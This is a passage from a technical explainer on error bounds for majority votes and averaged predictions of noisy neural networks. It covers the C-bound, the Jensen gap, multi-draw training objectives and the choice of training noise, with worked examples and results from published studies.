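The second-order bound can be looser than the first-order bound. If all draws err on the same tenth of the inputs, $T$ equals $e$ and the second-order bound is 40%, twice the first-order bound. The second-order bound is tighter exactly when $T$ is below $e/2$, meaning that when one draw errs, a second draw errs on the same input less than half the time. With two labels, two draws disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so $T = e - D/2$, where $D$ is the average rate of disagreement between two draws. The condition then becomes $D > e$.

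$J$ alone does not determine $T$, because $T$ depends on how the errors are spread over the inputs. But $T$ is easy to estimate from repeated noisy runs. If $k$ of $K$ runs err on an example, the fraction of pairs in which both err is $\frac{k(k-1)}{K(K-1)}$, and the average of this fraction over examples is an unbiased estimate of $T$.

Larger groups of draws can give even tighter bounds. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, review the binomial bound, which is twice the chance that at least half of $N$ draws err. It holds because this chance is at least 1/2 wherever the full vote errs. With one draw, the bound equals $2e$. When 10% of draws err on every input, it falls from 20% with one draw to 5.6% with three and 1.7% with five. However, a guarantee for unseen data must add an allowance for the limited number of examples, and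 the main term of that allowance grows in proportion to $N$.

### The C-bound

The bounds $2e$ and $4T$ each use one average. The *C-bound* uses both. The variance of $w$ across the examples is $T - e^2$. If $e$ is below 1/2, the vote errs only where $w$ exceeds its average by at least $1/2 - e$. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality states that a quantity exceeds its mean by $d$ or more with probability at most its variance divided by its variance plus $d^2$. Therefore

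$$V \;\le\; \frac{T-e^2}{(T-e^2) + (\tfrac12 - e)^2}.$$

The table compares the three bounds on the cases above.

| Which draws err | $e$ | Vote error $V$ | $2e$ | $4T$ | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of draws on every input | 10% | 0% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 49% of draws on every input | 49% | 0% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| 51% of draws on a tenth of inputs | 5.1% | 10% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
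| All draws on a tenth of inputs | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

When $w$ is the same on every input, its variance is zero and the C-bound correctly gives a vote error of zero. Masegosa and colleagues prove that the C-bound is never looser than $4T$ when $e$ and $T$ are known exactly. Like $4T$, it is tighter than $2e$ when $T$ is below $e/2$. Germain and colleagues show that, for two labels, no better bound is possible from $e$ and $T$ alone under this condition, since some distribution of $w$ with the same two averages has a vote error equal to the C-bound.

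Germain and colleagues also show that with $n$ equally weighted voters whose errors are independent across inputs, the C-bound is at most $1/\big(n(1-2e)^2\big)$. For 100 voters that are each wrong 30% of the time, this is 6.25%. This result does not generally apply to noise draws, even though the program samples them independently, because their errors are independent across inputs only if every input is equally hard. In practice, nearly every draw may get a blurred photograph wrong and a clear one right.

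The C-bound tracks the vote's real error much better than $e$ does. Germain and colleagues ran AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote out of very simple classifiers, on several two-label data sets and measured each vote at 20 stages of training, using examples held out from training. The average error of the individual voters showed no clear correlation with the vote's error, while the C-bound had an almost linear relation to it.

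### How tight the bounds are in practice

Masegosa and colleagues compared the bounds on random forests, each of which takes a vote among 100 decision trees grown on random resamples of the data. The bounds in the table include an allowance for limited data, so they are somewhat larger than the formulas above give.

| Data set | Single-tree error | Vote error | First-order bound | Second-order bound | C-bound |
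|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 labels) | 18.7% | 3.1% | 39.6% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Adult (2 labels) | 20.9% | 16.9% | 45.2% | 57.9% | 88.8% |
| Sensorless (11 labels) | 2.2% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Protein (3 labels) | 53.9% | 33.0% | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

The first-order bound was the tightest on most of the data sets, despite ignoring how errors combine. The allowance for limited data explains part of this. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, $T$ was 7.7%. Without the allowance, the three bounds would be 37.3%, 30.7% and 29.9%, so the C-bound would be the best instead of the worst. It suffers most because it divides by a quantity that also has to be estimated. (For two labels there are other forms of the C-bound, and the best of them gives 57.2% on Adult.)

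Estimating $T$ for a forest also requires examples that neither tree in a pair has trained on. On MNIST, the smallest such set had about 7,300 images, while the smallest set for a single tree had 20,400. Noise draws don't have this problem because they share one set of trained weights, so every draw can run on the same held-out examples. The second-order bound should therefore compare better for noisy networks than it did for forests.

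Even without any allowance, the bounds are far above the actual error. On MNIST, the vote's error was about 0.4 times $T$, while the second-order bound is 4 times $T$.

A bound can also be a poor target for training. When Masegosa and colleagues chose the trees' weights to minimise the first-order bound, nearly all the weight went to a few of the best trees, and the vote's error on MNIST rose from 3.1% to 16.0%. When they minimised the second-order bound, the error was 3.2%. Noise draws normally have equal weights, but if a noisy model will predict by vote, selecting it by its single-draw error carries a similar risk.

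Later work has mostly tried to reduce how much estimation loosens the bounds. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) trained votes by minimising a version of the C-bound that includes the allowance for estimation error, and obtained non-vacuous guarantees. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) found that a loose estimation step had weakened one refinement of the second-order bound. With a better step, the refinement was competitive with the original bound and sometimes tighter.

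Leblanc and Germain instead tighten the factor of two, using their exact relation. If the voters have unequal weights, it may be impossible to split them into two groups of nearly equal weight. The vote then errs only when clearly more than half of the weight is wrong, so $b$ is above 1/2. Their *partition bound* computes the smallest possible value of $b$ from the weights. On the Adult dataset, it guaranteed an error of at most 23.2%, compared with 46.9% for the first-order bound, 52.9% for the second-order bound and 74.5% for the C-bound.

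Leblanc and Germain train a separate predictor for each bound, and the one with the best guarantee is not always the most accurate. On Adult, the predictor trained for the partition bound had a test error of 21.7%, while the one trained for the second-order bound had 15.8%. On a data set of RNA sequences, the predictor trained for the partition bound had a guarantee of 24.7% and a test error of 23.6%, while the one trained for the first-order bound had a guarantee of 40.2% and a test error of 12.0%. The partition bound would add little for noise draws, because a large number of equal weights always splits into nearly equal halves, which brings the factor back to two.

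Bastian and colleagues avoid these conversions. Their method learns a distribution over sets of voting weights, samples one set, and bounds the error of the vote that uses it. They report substantially better guarantees than those from $2e$, $4T$ and similar bounds.

### When a vote beats a single draw

None of the bounds so far guarantees that voting helps. Theisen and colleagues give a condition under which it never hurts, which they call *competence*. For every $t$ between 0 and 1/2, it requires

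$$\Pr\big(t \le w < \tfrac12\big) \;\ge\; \Pr\big(\tfrac12 \le w \le 1-t\big).$$

If the vote wins narrowly at least as often as it loses narrowly, whatever margin counts as narrow, then $V \le e$.

The reason lies in how each input contributes to $e$ and $V$. An input where the vote is wrong adds 1 to the count of vote errors but only $w$ to the count of single-draw errors, a difference of $1-w$. An input where the vote is right adds $w$ to the single-draw count and nothing to the vote count. Competence ensures that the total of $w$ over inputs where the vote is right is at least as large as the total of $1-w$ over inputs where it is wrong. The example with 51% of draws wrong on a tenth of the inputs fails the condition because the vote is narrowly wrong on those inputs and is never narrowly right.

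Theisen and colleagues also prove that competence halves the second-order bound to $2T$. Competence can fail because of exact ties, which are common with a small even number of voters. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a slightly weaker condition and a fixed rule for breaking ties give the same results.

The vote's error rate is also at least $e - D$ for any set of voters, competent or not. If two draws disagree on only 2% of inputs, voting can lower the error by at most 2 percentage points. For two labels and competent voters, the vote's error rate lies between $e - D$ and the smaller of $e$ and $2e - D$. With $e$ at 10% and $D$ at 15%, such a vote is wrong at most 5% of the time.

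Experiments support the link with disagreement. Theisen and colleagues measured the correlation between the relative improvement from voting, $(e-V)/e$, and $D/e$. It was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two. Competence held in nearly all their tests. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, possibly because the test sets were small.

The improvement was small for networks that fit their training data perfectly. On all seven tasks, separately fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT disagreed less often than they erred, and voting helped little. Voting helped much more in ensembles whose members were random samples from a distribution over network weights. Injected weight noise also produces random samples of weights, but if the noise is weak, the sampled networks may almost always agree, so a user has to measure $D$ for the specific noise they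 inject.

Kim and colleagues examine how far the constant 4 in the second-order bound can be lowered for real networks. They define the *polarization* of an ensemble as the share of inputs on which more than half of the members err, divided by $T$. Polarization is at most 4, and at most 2 for competent ensembles. They conjecture that it is below 4/3 for ensembles of independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly. This held for all but one of the ensembles they tested that met these conditions.

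In Kim and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, the C-bound and the earlier bound by Theisen and colleagues were much larger than the average error of a single network. Kim and colleagues then estimated the vote error of larger ensembles by setting the polarization to 4/3 and measuring the errors and disagreements of just three networks. These estimates were very close to the measured values, but they are not guarantees. The conjecture does not cover noise draws from one set of weights, but the polarization of a noisy network can be calculated directly from the values of $w$ in repeated noisy runs.

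## Measuring the gap and tightening the bound

The noisy training loss $J$ exceeds the averaged predictor's loss by the Jensen gap. This gap is both the slack in the bound and the reduction in loss from averaging over many noise draws instead of using one. $J$ alone does not determine the gap's size, but anyone who can run the model can measure it. They can also tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities from several draws before taking the logarithm, either when evaluating a finished model or at every training step.

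### What the gap depends on

Multiplying every draw's probability for the true label by the same factor leaves the gap unchanged, because it shifts both losses by the same amount. For example, draws of 0.09 and 0.05 have the same gap as draws of 0.9 and 0.5. Melis and colleagues point out that this suggests the gap depends on the spread of the probabilities relative to their mean.

A short expansion makes this precise. Let $m$ be the mean over draws of the true label's probability $p$, and $v$ its variance. Near $m$,

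$$-\ln p \;\approx\; -\ln m - \frac{p-m}{m} + \frac{(p-m)^2}{2m^2}.$$

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term and leaves

$$\text{Jensen gap} \;\approx\; \frac{v}{2m^2}.$$

For draws of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance 0.04, so the approximation gives 0.041 nats against a true gap of 0.043. For draws of 0.99 and 0.01 it gives 0.48 nats, but the true gap is 1.61.

The second estimate fails because the expansion ignores how steeply the log-loss rises near zero. If two equally likely draws are $m(1+r)$ and $m(1-r)$, the true gap is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$ and the estimate is $r^2/2$. As $r$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches 0.5 while the gap grows without limit. The estimate can also be far too high. If 1% of draws give the true label a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0.01, the estimate is 12.3 nats and the gap is 0.64.

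Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, replace the approximation with bounds that always hold. They write $-\ln p$ exactly, as its tangent at $m$ plus $h(p)\,(p-m)^2$, where

$$h(p) = \frac{\ln(m/p)}{(p-m)^2} + \frac{1}{m(p-m)}.$$

Averaging gives a gap of exactly $\mathbb{E}[h(p)(p-m)^2]$. Since $h$ falls as $p$ rises, if every draw lies between $a$ and $b$ then

$$h(b)\,v \;\le\; \text{Jensen gap} \;\le\; h(a)\,v.$$

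The lower bound is always available, because $b=1$ works for any classifier. The upper bound requires a positive floor under the probabilities, and it grows without limit as that floor approaches zero. The mean and variance alone cannot give an upper bound on the gap, because a few draws very close to zero hardly change either of them but can raise $J$ without limit.

*Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* (Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski, 2025) carries the expansion further. Its lower bound uses averages of higher powers of $p$, and its upper bound uses averages of powers of $1/p$. The table shows the three-power version for the two examples. For the earlier bound, $a$ and $b$ are the smaller and larger draws.

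| Estimate of the gap (nats) | Draws of 0.9 and 0.5 | Draws of 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.043 | 1.61 |
| Variance over twice the squared mean | 0.041 | 0.48 |
| Liao and Berg | 0.034 to 0.051 | 0.30 to 2.93 |
| Mazur and colleagues, three powers | 0.041 to 0.045 | 0.48 to about 19,000 |

The extra terms help when the draws agree but do great harm when they don't, because a single probability of 0.01 contributes $100^3$ to the average of $1/p^3$. Mazur and colleagues present the method as more effective only under certain conditions, and note that it is more precise when the values stay close to their mean. They also show that if the log-losses of the draws follow a normal distribution, the gap is exactly half their variance. This is only a rule of thumb for classifiers, because their log-losses can't be negative. For draws of 0.9 and 0.5, it gives a gap of 0.043.

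Someone who can run the model can measure the gap without these formulas by freezing the weights, running $K$ draws on each example, and subtracting the log-loss of the average probability from the average log-loss. On average this slightly underestimates the gap, because the average of $K$ independent draws still has $1/K$ of the variance of a single draw. When the draws mostly agree, the estimate misses about $1/K$ of the gap, so eight draws capture about seven eighths of it.

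*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) measured this on 512 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs sorted into ten classes. The noise draws were random crops and flips of each image. The log-loss fell substantially from one draw to two, but hardly at all beyond eight.

When the bound is tight, the guarantee is accurate but averaging gains little. If the gap is 0.0004 nats, $J$ is almost exactly the averaged predictor's loss, and a single draw would do nearly as well with a fraction of the compute.

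### A lower J can come with a worse ensemble

Suppose there are two labels, and model A gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on half of its noise draws and 0.2 on the other half. Model B gives it 0.5 on every draw.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training loss $J$ | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| Mean probability of the true label | 0.595 | 0.5 |
| Loss of the averaged predictor | 0.519 | 0.693 |

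Anyone choosing by $J$ would pick B, even though A's averaged predictor is right and B's is no better than a coin flip. Picking B is a mistake only for a user who will use the averaged predictor. It is reasonable for a user who will predict with single draws, since A's single draws are also wrong half the time and have the higher expected loss.

$J$ is the averaged predictor's loss plus the gap, so ordinary noisy training penalises disagreement between draws as heavily as it penalises that predictor's loss. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) shows that when the models' weights can be adjusted in training, putting all the weight on the best single model always minimises the average loss, because that loss is a weighted average of the models' losses. This also gives the best averaged predictor only if no mixture beats that single model. With injected noise of a fixed size,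 training can't discard the noisy models, but it can reduce $J$ by making the network less sensitive to the noise, even where some variation would improve the averaged predictor.

Masegosa proposes subtracting part of the gap from the objective. By a *second-order Jensen bound*, for each example,

$$\text{averaged predictor's loss} \;\le\; J(x,y) - \frac{v}{2\,p_{\max}^2},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that any draw gives to the true label. Since $p_{\max}$ is at most 1, subtracting $v/2$ is always safe. A tighter version subtracts $h(p_{\max})\,v$, the lower bound of Liao and Berg.

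For model A, the simpler version lowers the bound from 0.810 to 0.730, which is still above B's 0.693. The tighter version lowers it to 0.655 and so ranks the two models correctly. The form of the correction can therefore change the ranking. *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality* (2021) gives a variant that measures disagreement by squared differences between log-probabilities. It multiplies these differences by the squared ratio of the smallest probability to the largest, so it subtracts only 0.007 nats for model A.

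Masegosa tested the two corrections on small networks with 20 hidden units, using CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Some runs drew the weights from a learned Gaussian distribution, which is a form of weight noise. Others trained ensembles whose members started from identical weights and saw the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. Both corrections generally improved test log-loss, and the tighter one improved it more. However, when networks with Gaussian weights labelled CIFAR-10 images, no version beat a single ordinary network.

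### Averaging several draws in each training step

Noh and colleagues tighten the bound without estimating the gap. For each training example they draw the noise $S$ times and average the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$J_S = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_S}\left[-\ln\left(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x,\varepsilon_s)\right)\right].$$

With one draw, this is $J$. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) introduced a bound of this kind for generative models, which learn to produce data.

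$J_S$ is the expected loss of an ensemble that averages $S$ draws, so by the earlier leave-one-out argument it never rises as $S$ grows. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) offers the intuition that the loss improves because the average of more draws is less likely to fall near zero, where the logarithm is steepest.

$J_S$ is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss of every ensemble with $S$ or more draws. The bound does not cover smaller ensembles, so a low $J_8$ does not guarantee a low loss for someone who can make only two draws per prediction. For model A, two independent draws are both 0.99 a quarter of the time, both 0.2 a quarter of the time, and one of each otherwise. This gives $J_2 = 0.664$, already below B's 0.693.

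This tighter bound requires no retraining, only eight noisy runs per example to compute $J_8$ for a finished model. The expected error rate of an eight-draw ensemble is at most $J_8/\ln 2$, just as that of a single draw is at most $J/\ln 2$.

Training on $J_S$ changes how much each draw contributes to the update. The gradient of minus the logarithm of a sum is minus the sum of the gradients, divided by the sum. Since the gradient of $p_s$ is $p_s$ times the gradient of $\ln p_s$, the update becomes

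$$\sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s\,\nabla\big[-\ln p_s\big], \qquad w_s = \frac{p_s}{\sum_{t=1}^{S} p_t},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that draw $s$ gives to the true label. The program runs the network forwards and backwards once per draw, computes the weights $w_s$, and combines the gradients. Ordinary training on several draws would weight them equally. For a pair of 0.99 and 0.2, the new weights are 0.83 and 0.17.

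Noh and colleagues tried this with a dropout rate of one half in a 28-layer Wide ResNet, an image classifier. The table gives the average test error over three random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 3.88% | 19.12% |
| One draw, four times the iterations | 4.48% | 20.70% |
| Four draws | 3.58% | 18.01% |
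| Eight draws | 3.55% | 17.63% |

Running the ordinary method for longer made the errors worse, so the benefit did not come from more computation alone. Gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy on questions about images rose from 60.19% to 60.41% with eight draws. Accuracy in recognising actions in videos rose from 92.49% to 92.73% with five draws and did not improve with more.

But these experiments don't measure the ensemble bound, because Noh and colleagues predicted with the noise switched off. Their results show that training on $J_S$ can produce better weights for ordinary dropout prediction. They don't show how much closer $J_S$ was to the averaged predictor's loss, or how well that predictor performed.

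Using several draws per example also makes the gradient less random, whether or not the program averages the probabilities first, and this may be another reason for the improvement. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, isolated this effect with random image transformations. They averaged the losses of several transformed copies of each image, so their objective was still $J$ and the bound was no tighter. Even so, on CIFAR-100 with large batches and the same number of updates, four copies per image raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.7%. On ImageNet, eight copies gave 78.6% after 128 passes through the data, while one copy peaked at 77.3% after 512.

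These gains are about as large as those from $J_S$ on CIFAR-100, although the noise and training settings differ. Fort and colleagues also checked dropout in Wide ResNets and found no benefit from the randomness it adds to the gradient. Noh and colleagues did not report results from averaging the losses of the same four or eight draws, which would separate the two explanations. Part of their improvement may therefore not come from a tighter bound.

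Nabarro and colleagues came closer to testing the ensemble itself. They trained image classifiers on probabilities averaged over several transformed copies of each image, then predicted by averaging over ten copies. To keep the computation equal, they cut the number of passes through the data in proportion to the number of copies. Training with more copies helped substantially on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it helped a little, with no gain beyond two copies, and the results on clothing pictures were mixed.

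### Less pressure on bad draws

Tightening the bound for the ensemble weakens the objective for its individual members. Suppose two draws give the true label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives each draw half the weight, while $J_2$ gives the bad draw a weight of 0.01. The push to raise that draw's score for the true label is then fifty times weaker, even though someone who uses single draws would most want that draw to improve.

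*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* presents this tolerance as an advantage. The one-draw objective heavily penalises samples that fail to explain the data, yet a model may need only a fifth of its samples to be good. This reasoning applies only partly to classifiers. In a generative model, a few excellent samples can make up for many bad ones because their contributions have no fixed upper limit. A classifier's probabilities are at most 1, so if a tenth of the draws give the true label almost no probability, the average can't exceed about 0.9.

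Those bad draws still add little to the ensemble's loss. Suppose a tenth of the draws give the true label a probability of 0.0001 and the rest give it 1. Then $J$ is 0.921 nats, but the averaged predictor's loss is only 0.105 nats. Training on $J_S$ with a large $S$ would do little to fix the bad tenth, and a buyer whose noisy chip matched one of those draws would get a useless product.

Averaging logits during training puts even less pressure on each draw to be correct. In a two-label example from Nabarro and colleagues, one draw has logits of 10 and −10 and the other has −1 and 1. If the first label is true, the second draw is wrong. The averaged logits are 4.5 and −4.5, which give the true label a probability of 0.9999, so training does very little to correct the second draw. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the true label only 0.56. In their experiments, training on logits averaged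 over more copies sharply reduced accuracy on untransformed images. Averaging at prediction time avoided most of this loss.

Another objection applies only if training also learns the distribution the samples are drawn from. *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (Finke and Thiéry, 2019) describes how the gradients for the network that proposes the samples break down as the number of samples grows. Injected noise usually has a fixed distribution, so there is no such network to train.

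### Rewarding disagreement

Since the averaged predictor's loss is $J$ minus the gap, it is tempting to train for a larger gap. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on ensembles of separate networks, using the objective

$$\text{loss of the averaged predictor} + (1+\gamma)\times\text{Jensen gap}.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training on the average loss of the members. A negative $\gamma$ encourages disagreement and a positive one discourages it. At $\gamma=-1$, training minimizes only the ensemble's own loss. The experiments also included three other measures of disagreement, with 574 ensembles trained in all.

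Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and caused no statistically significant change in another 29%. On ImageNet, three large networks reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.10% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.16% at $\gamma=-0.9$. Discouraging disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better, but it harmed more than half of the small-network ones.

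Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to confident, correct predictions. If every member gives the true label a probability of 0.99, they can disagree much more only if at least one member lowers its probability, which makes the average worse. Large networks make many such predictions, and the training objective can't restrict the disagreement to test inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues found that the ordinary ensemble was already right on most of the test images where disagreement had grown most. Large ensembles that predict numbers did benefit from disagreement, as this explanation implies, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

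Training only on the ensemble's own loss has a related problem. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) finds that jointly trained ensembles generally do worse than independently trained ones, even though they are trained on the loss that matters at test time. Joint training inflates the apparent diversity of members that are really alike, and the ensemble then generalises badly. Noise draws may be less prone to this, because each draw is new and training cannot give it a fixed role relative to the others, but the result is still a reason to check $J_S$ on held-out data.

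Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, found a similar split between small and large networks using a second-order bound. Training on the average loss minus a variance term improved ensembles of LeNet5, a small image classifier. With ResNet20, a deeper network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the results were similar to those of ordinary training or worse. The variance term cannot exceed the members' average loss, so when the training loss is close to zero, training has almost no disagreement to reward. The members can still disagree on new data, where their average loss is higher.

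This suggests one reason Noh and colleagues could improve a large network with an objective that tolerates disagreement. Dropping half the signals can keep the training loss well above zero and make fully confident predictions rarer, although Noh and colleagues did not report the training losses needed to check this. Of the experiments that explicitly reward disagreement, only Masegosa's runs with Gaussian weights used noisy versions of a single network, and those networks were tiny. For a strong network with injected noise, it is safer to train on $J$ or $J_S$ and to judge any reward for disagreement by the averaged predictor's loss on held-out data.

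## Choosing the training noise, or matching noise from hardware

Some users choose which noise to inject and how much. Others get their noise from a chip or a radio link and must imitate it in training. In both cases, $J$ bounds the loss only under the noise used to compute it. Matching the training noise to the prediction noise is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't always give the most accurate ensemble.

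### What small noise does to the fitted function

Let $L(x)$ be the noise-free log-loss on one example, seen as a function of its input $x$. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the input. For small noise,

$$L(x+\varepsilon) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon^\top \nabla L(x) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different entries also average to zero, while each squared entry averages to $\sigma^2$. This leaves

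$$J(x,y) \;\approx\; L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr} H.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr} H$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$ and measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the example. Training with a little Gaussian noise is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on curvature, whose strength is proportional to $\sigma^2$. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives the same formula.

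With squared error, $L = (f(x)-y)^2$, and the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr} H = \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,(f-y)\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f.$$

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that the second part drops out near the best fit, because $f(x)$ is close to the average target for the input $x$ and so $f-y$ averages to nearly zero. The remaining part penalises the squared slope of the fitted function. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way to stabilise a fit by penalising steep or large solutions.

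For a classifier, let $p$ be the probability of the true label. The penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr} H = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\nabla \ln p\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

The first part is the Jensen gap. For small noise, the variance of $p$ over noise draws is about $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2$, and the gap is about this variance divided by $2p^2$. The second part is the change in loss from replacing the noise-free predictor with the averaged predictor, and it can be positive or negative.

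The expansion fails for larger noise because it uses only derivatives at the clean input. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, the logit of the true label is $8x$, and the logit of the other label is 0. At $x=1$ the noise-free loss is 0.0003 nats. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the expansion gives 0.00044 and the true $J$ is 0.00046. With $\sigma = 1$, the expansion gives 0.011 but the true $J$ is 0.716, because about 16% of the draws cross the decision boundary at $x=0$, which the curvature at $x=1$ barely reflects.

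Noise that looks small on each pixel can still move an image a long way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves it a distance of about $0.25\sqrt{3072} \approx 14$. The expansion can suggest what kind of function the noise favours, but it can't replace measuring $J$.

Other kinds of noise lead to other penalties. Impulse noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, which on average pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. Because this noise doesn't have mean zero, a first-order term survives, which Wiemann and colleagues give as

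$$\sigma\,(\tfrac12 - x)^\top\nabla L(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the share of pixels replaced. The term depends on how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, and the weight is largest for black and white pixels. Their formula leaves out some terms proportional to $\sigma^2$. They use shares as high as 0.65, where those terms need not be small.

### J covers only the noise used to compute it

Suppose a model has the noisy training loss $J_\sigma$ under Gaussian input noise of level $\sigma$, but predicts under a lower level $\sigma'$. Since log-loss is never negative, the new average loss is at most $J_\sigma$ times the largest ratio between the two noise densities. That ratio is largest at zero noise, so for an input of $d$ numbers

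$$J_{\sigma'} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\right)^{d} J_\sigma \qquad (\sigma' < \sigma).$$

Halving the noise can at most double the loss when the input is a single number, but with 3,072 numbers, lowering the noise by 1% multiplies the bound by more than $10^{13}$. If the prediction noise is higher than the training noise, the ratio has no maximum and this argument gives no bound.

The remedy is to measure $J$ again on the finished model under the prediction noise. The new value bounds the averaged predictor's loss regardless of the noise used in training. The training noise then matters only through its effect on the weights.

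Cohen and colleagues fixed a vote predictor's prediction noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise to see which level gave the best weights. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Training noise that matched the prediction noise did best, and too little seemed to hurt more than too much.

Results for a language model also suggest that training with more noise than the hardware has is fairly safe. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B with 6.7% weight noise, then tested it on HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how a short text continues. Accuracy was 67.7% at 6.7% noise, 75.3% at 4% and 77.7% at 1%, compared with 78.9% for the noiseless digital baseline. These figures don't show whether training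 at 4% would have given higher accuracy on a chip with 4% noise.

### When training noise helps a vote

In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) choose the noise levels for training and prediction separately, calling them $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They consider two labels and write $h(x)$ for the probability that an input $x$ has label 1. They assume that training finds the *Bayes classifier*, which makes the fewest possible errors on the training distribution. Without training noise, this classifier assigns label 1 wherever $h(x)$ is at least one half. With training noise, they assume it assigns label 1 wherever the average of $h$ over the noise around $x$ is at least one half. The model then predicts by vote under noise of level $\beta$, and they count its errors on clean inputs.

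The formula for noisy training is exact only where inputs are equally common all around $x$. Otherwise, a noisy input is more likely to have come from a nearby region with many examples than from one with few, so the correct average gives more weight to that region. Images are far from evenly distributed, so the theorems apply to simplified data.

Whether training noise helps depends on the *interference distance*, the gap between separate regions with label 1. Suppose these regions are discs in a plane and everything else has label 0. Less than half of the area around a point on the edge of a disc lies inside the disc, so averaging over noise changes the answer there to 0 and the disc shrinks. If the discs are far apart, noisy training shrinks each one and the vote shrinks it again. Pal and Sulam construct a family of ball-shaped regions, separated by more than the reach of either noise,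 for which training with any noise gives more errors than training without it. They also prove an upper bound on the extra errors for more general data, and the bound increases with both $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

When the gaps are narrow, training noise can fill them. In this example, adapted from their paper, inputs are spread evenly from −15 to 25. The label is 1 from 0 to 4.5 and from 5.5 to 10, and 0 elsewhere. The vote uses noise spread evenly from −9.5 to 9.5.

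| Training noise | Where the trained classifier answers 1 | Single-draw error under the voting noise | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 4.5 and 5.5 to 10 | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 10 | 23.9% | 2.5% |
| −9.5 to 9.5 (matched) | Nowhere | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Without training noise, the regions with label 1 have a total length of 9, less than half of the 19 units that the voting noise covers, so the vote always returns 0. A little training noise fills the gap between 4.5 and 5.5 and raises the total to 10, just over half, so the vote returns 1 everywhere from 0 to 10 and is wrong only inside the gap. If the gap were 2 wide instead of 1, the same training noise would not fill it and would not help.

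Training with matched noise does no better here than training without noise, although it gives the lowest single-draw error. It also gives the only finite $J$ under the voting noise, because the other two classifiers are completely certain of the wrong label on some noisy inputs.

These results don't contradict the Jensen bound, which compares ways of predicting with the same weights, not weights from different training runs. The Jensen bound also doesn't cover the number of errors made by voting. A separate bound limits that number to twice the single-draw error, and it holds in every row of the table.

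Pal and Sulam also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many noise levels between 0 and 1. They measured each network's vote error under a range of prediction noise, using 100 draws per image for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. Some training noise always helped, but the best training level often differed from the prediction level. In simulations with discs of radius 10, training noise never helped when the discs were at least 3 apart. When the discs were closer, it tended to help once the prediction noise was strong enough. The benefit of training noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 resembles the result for these closer discs.

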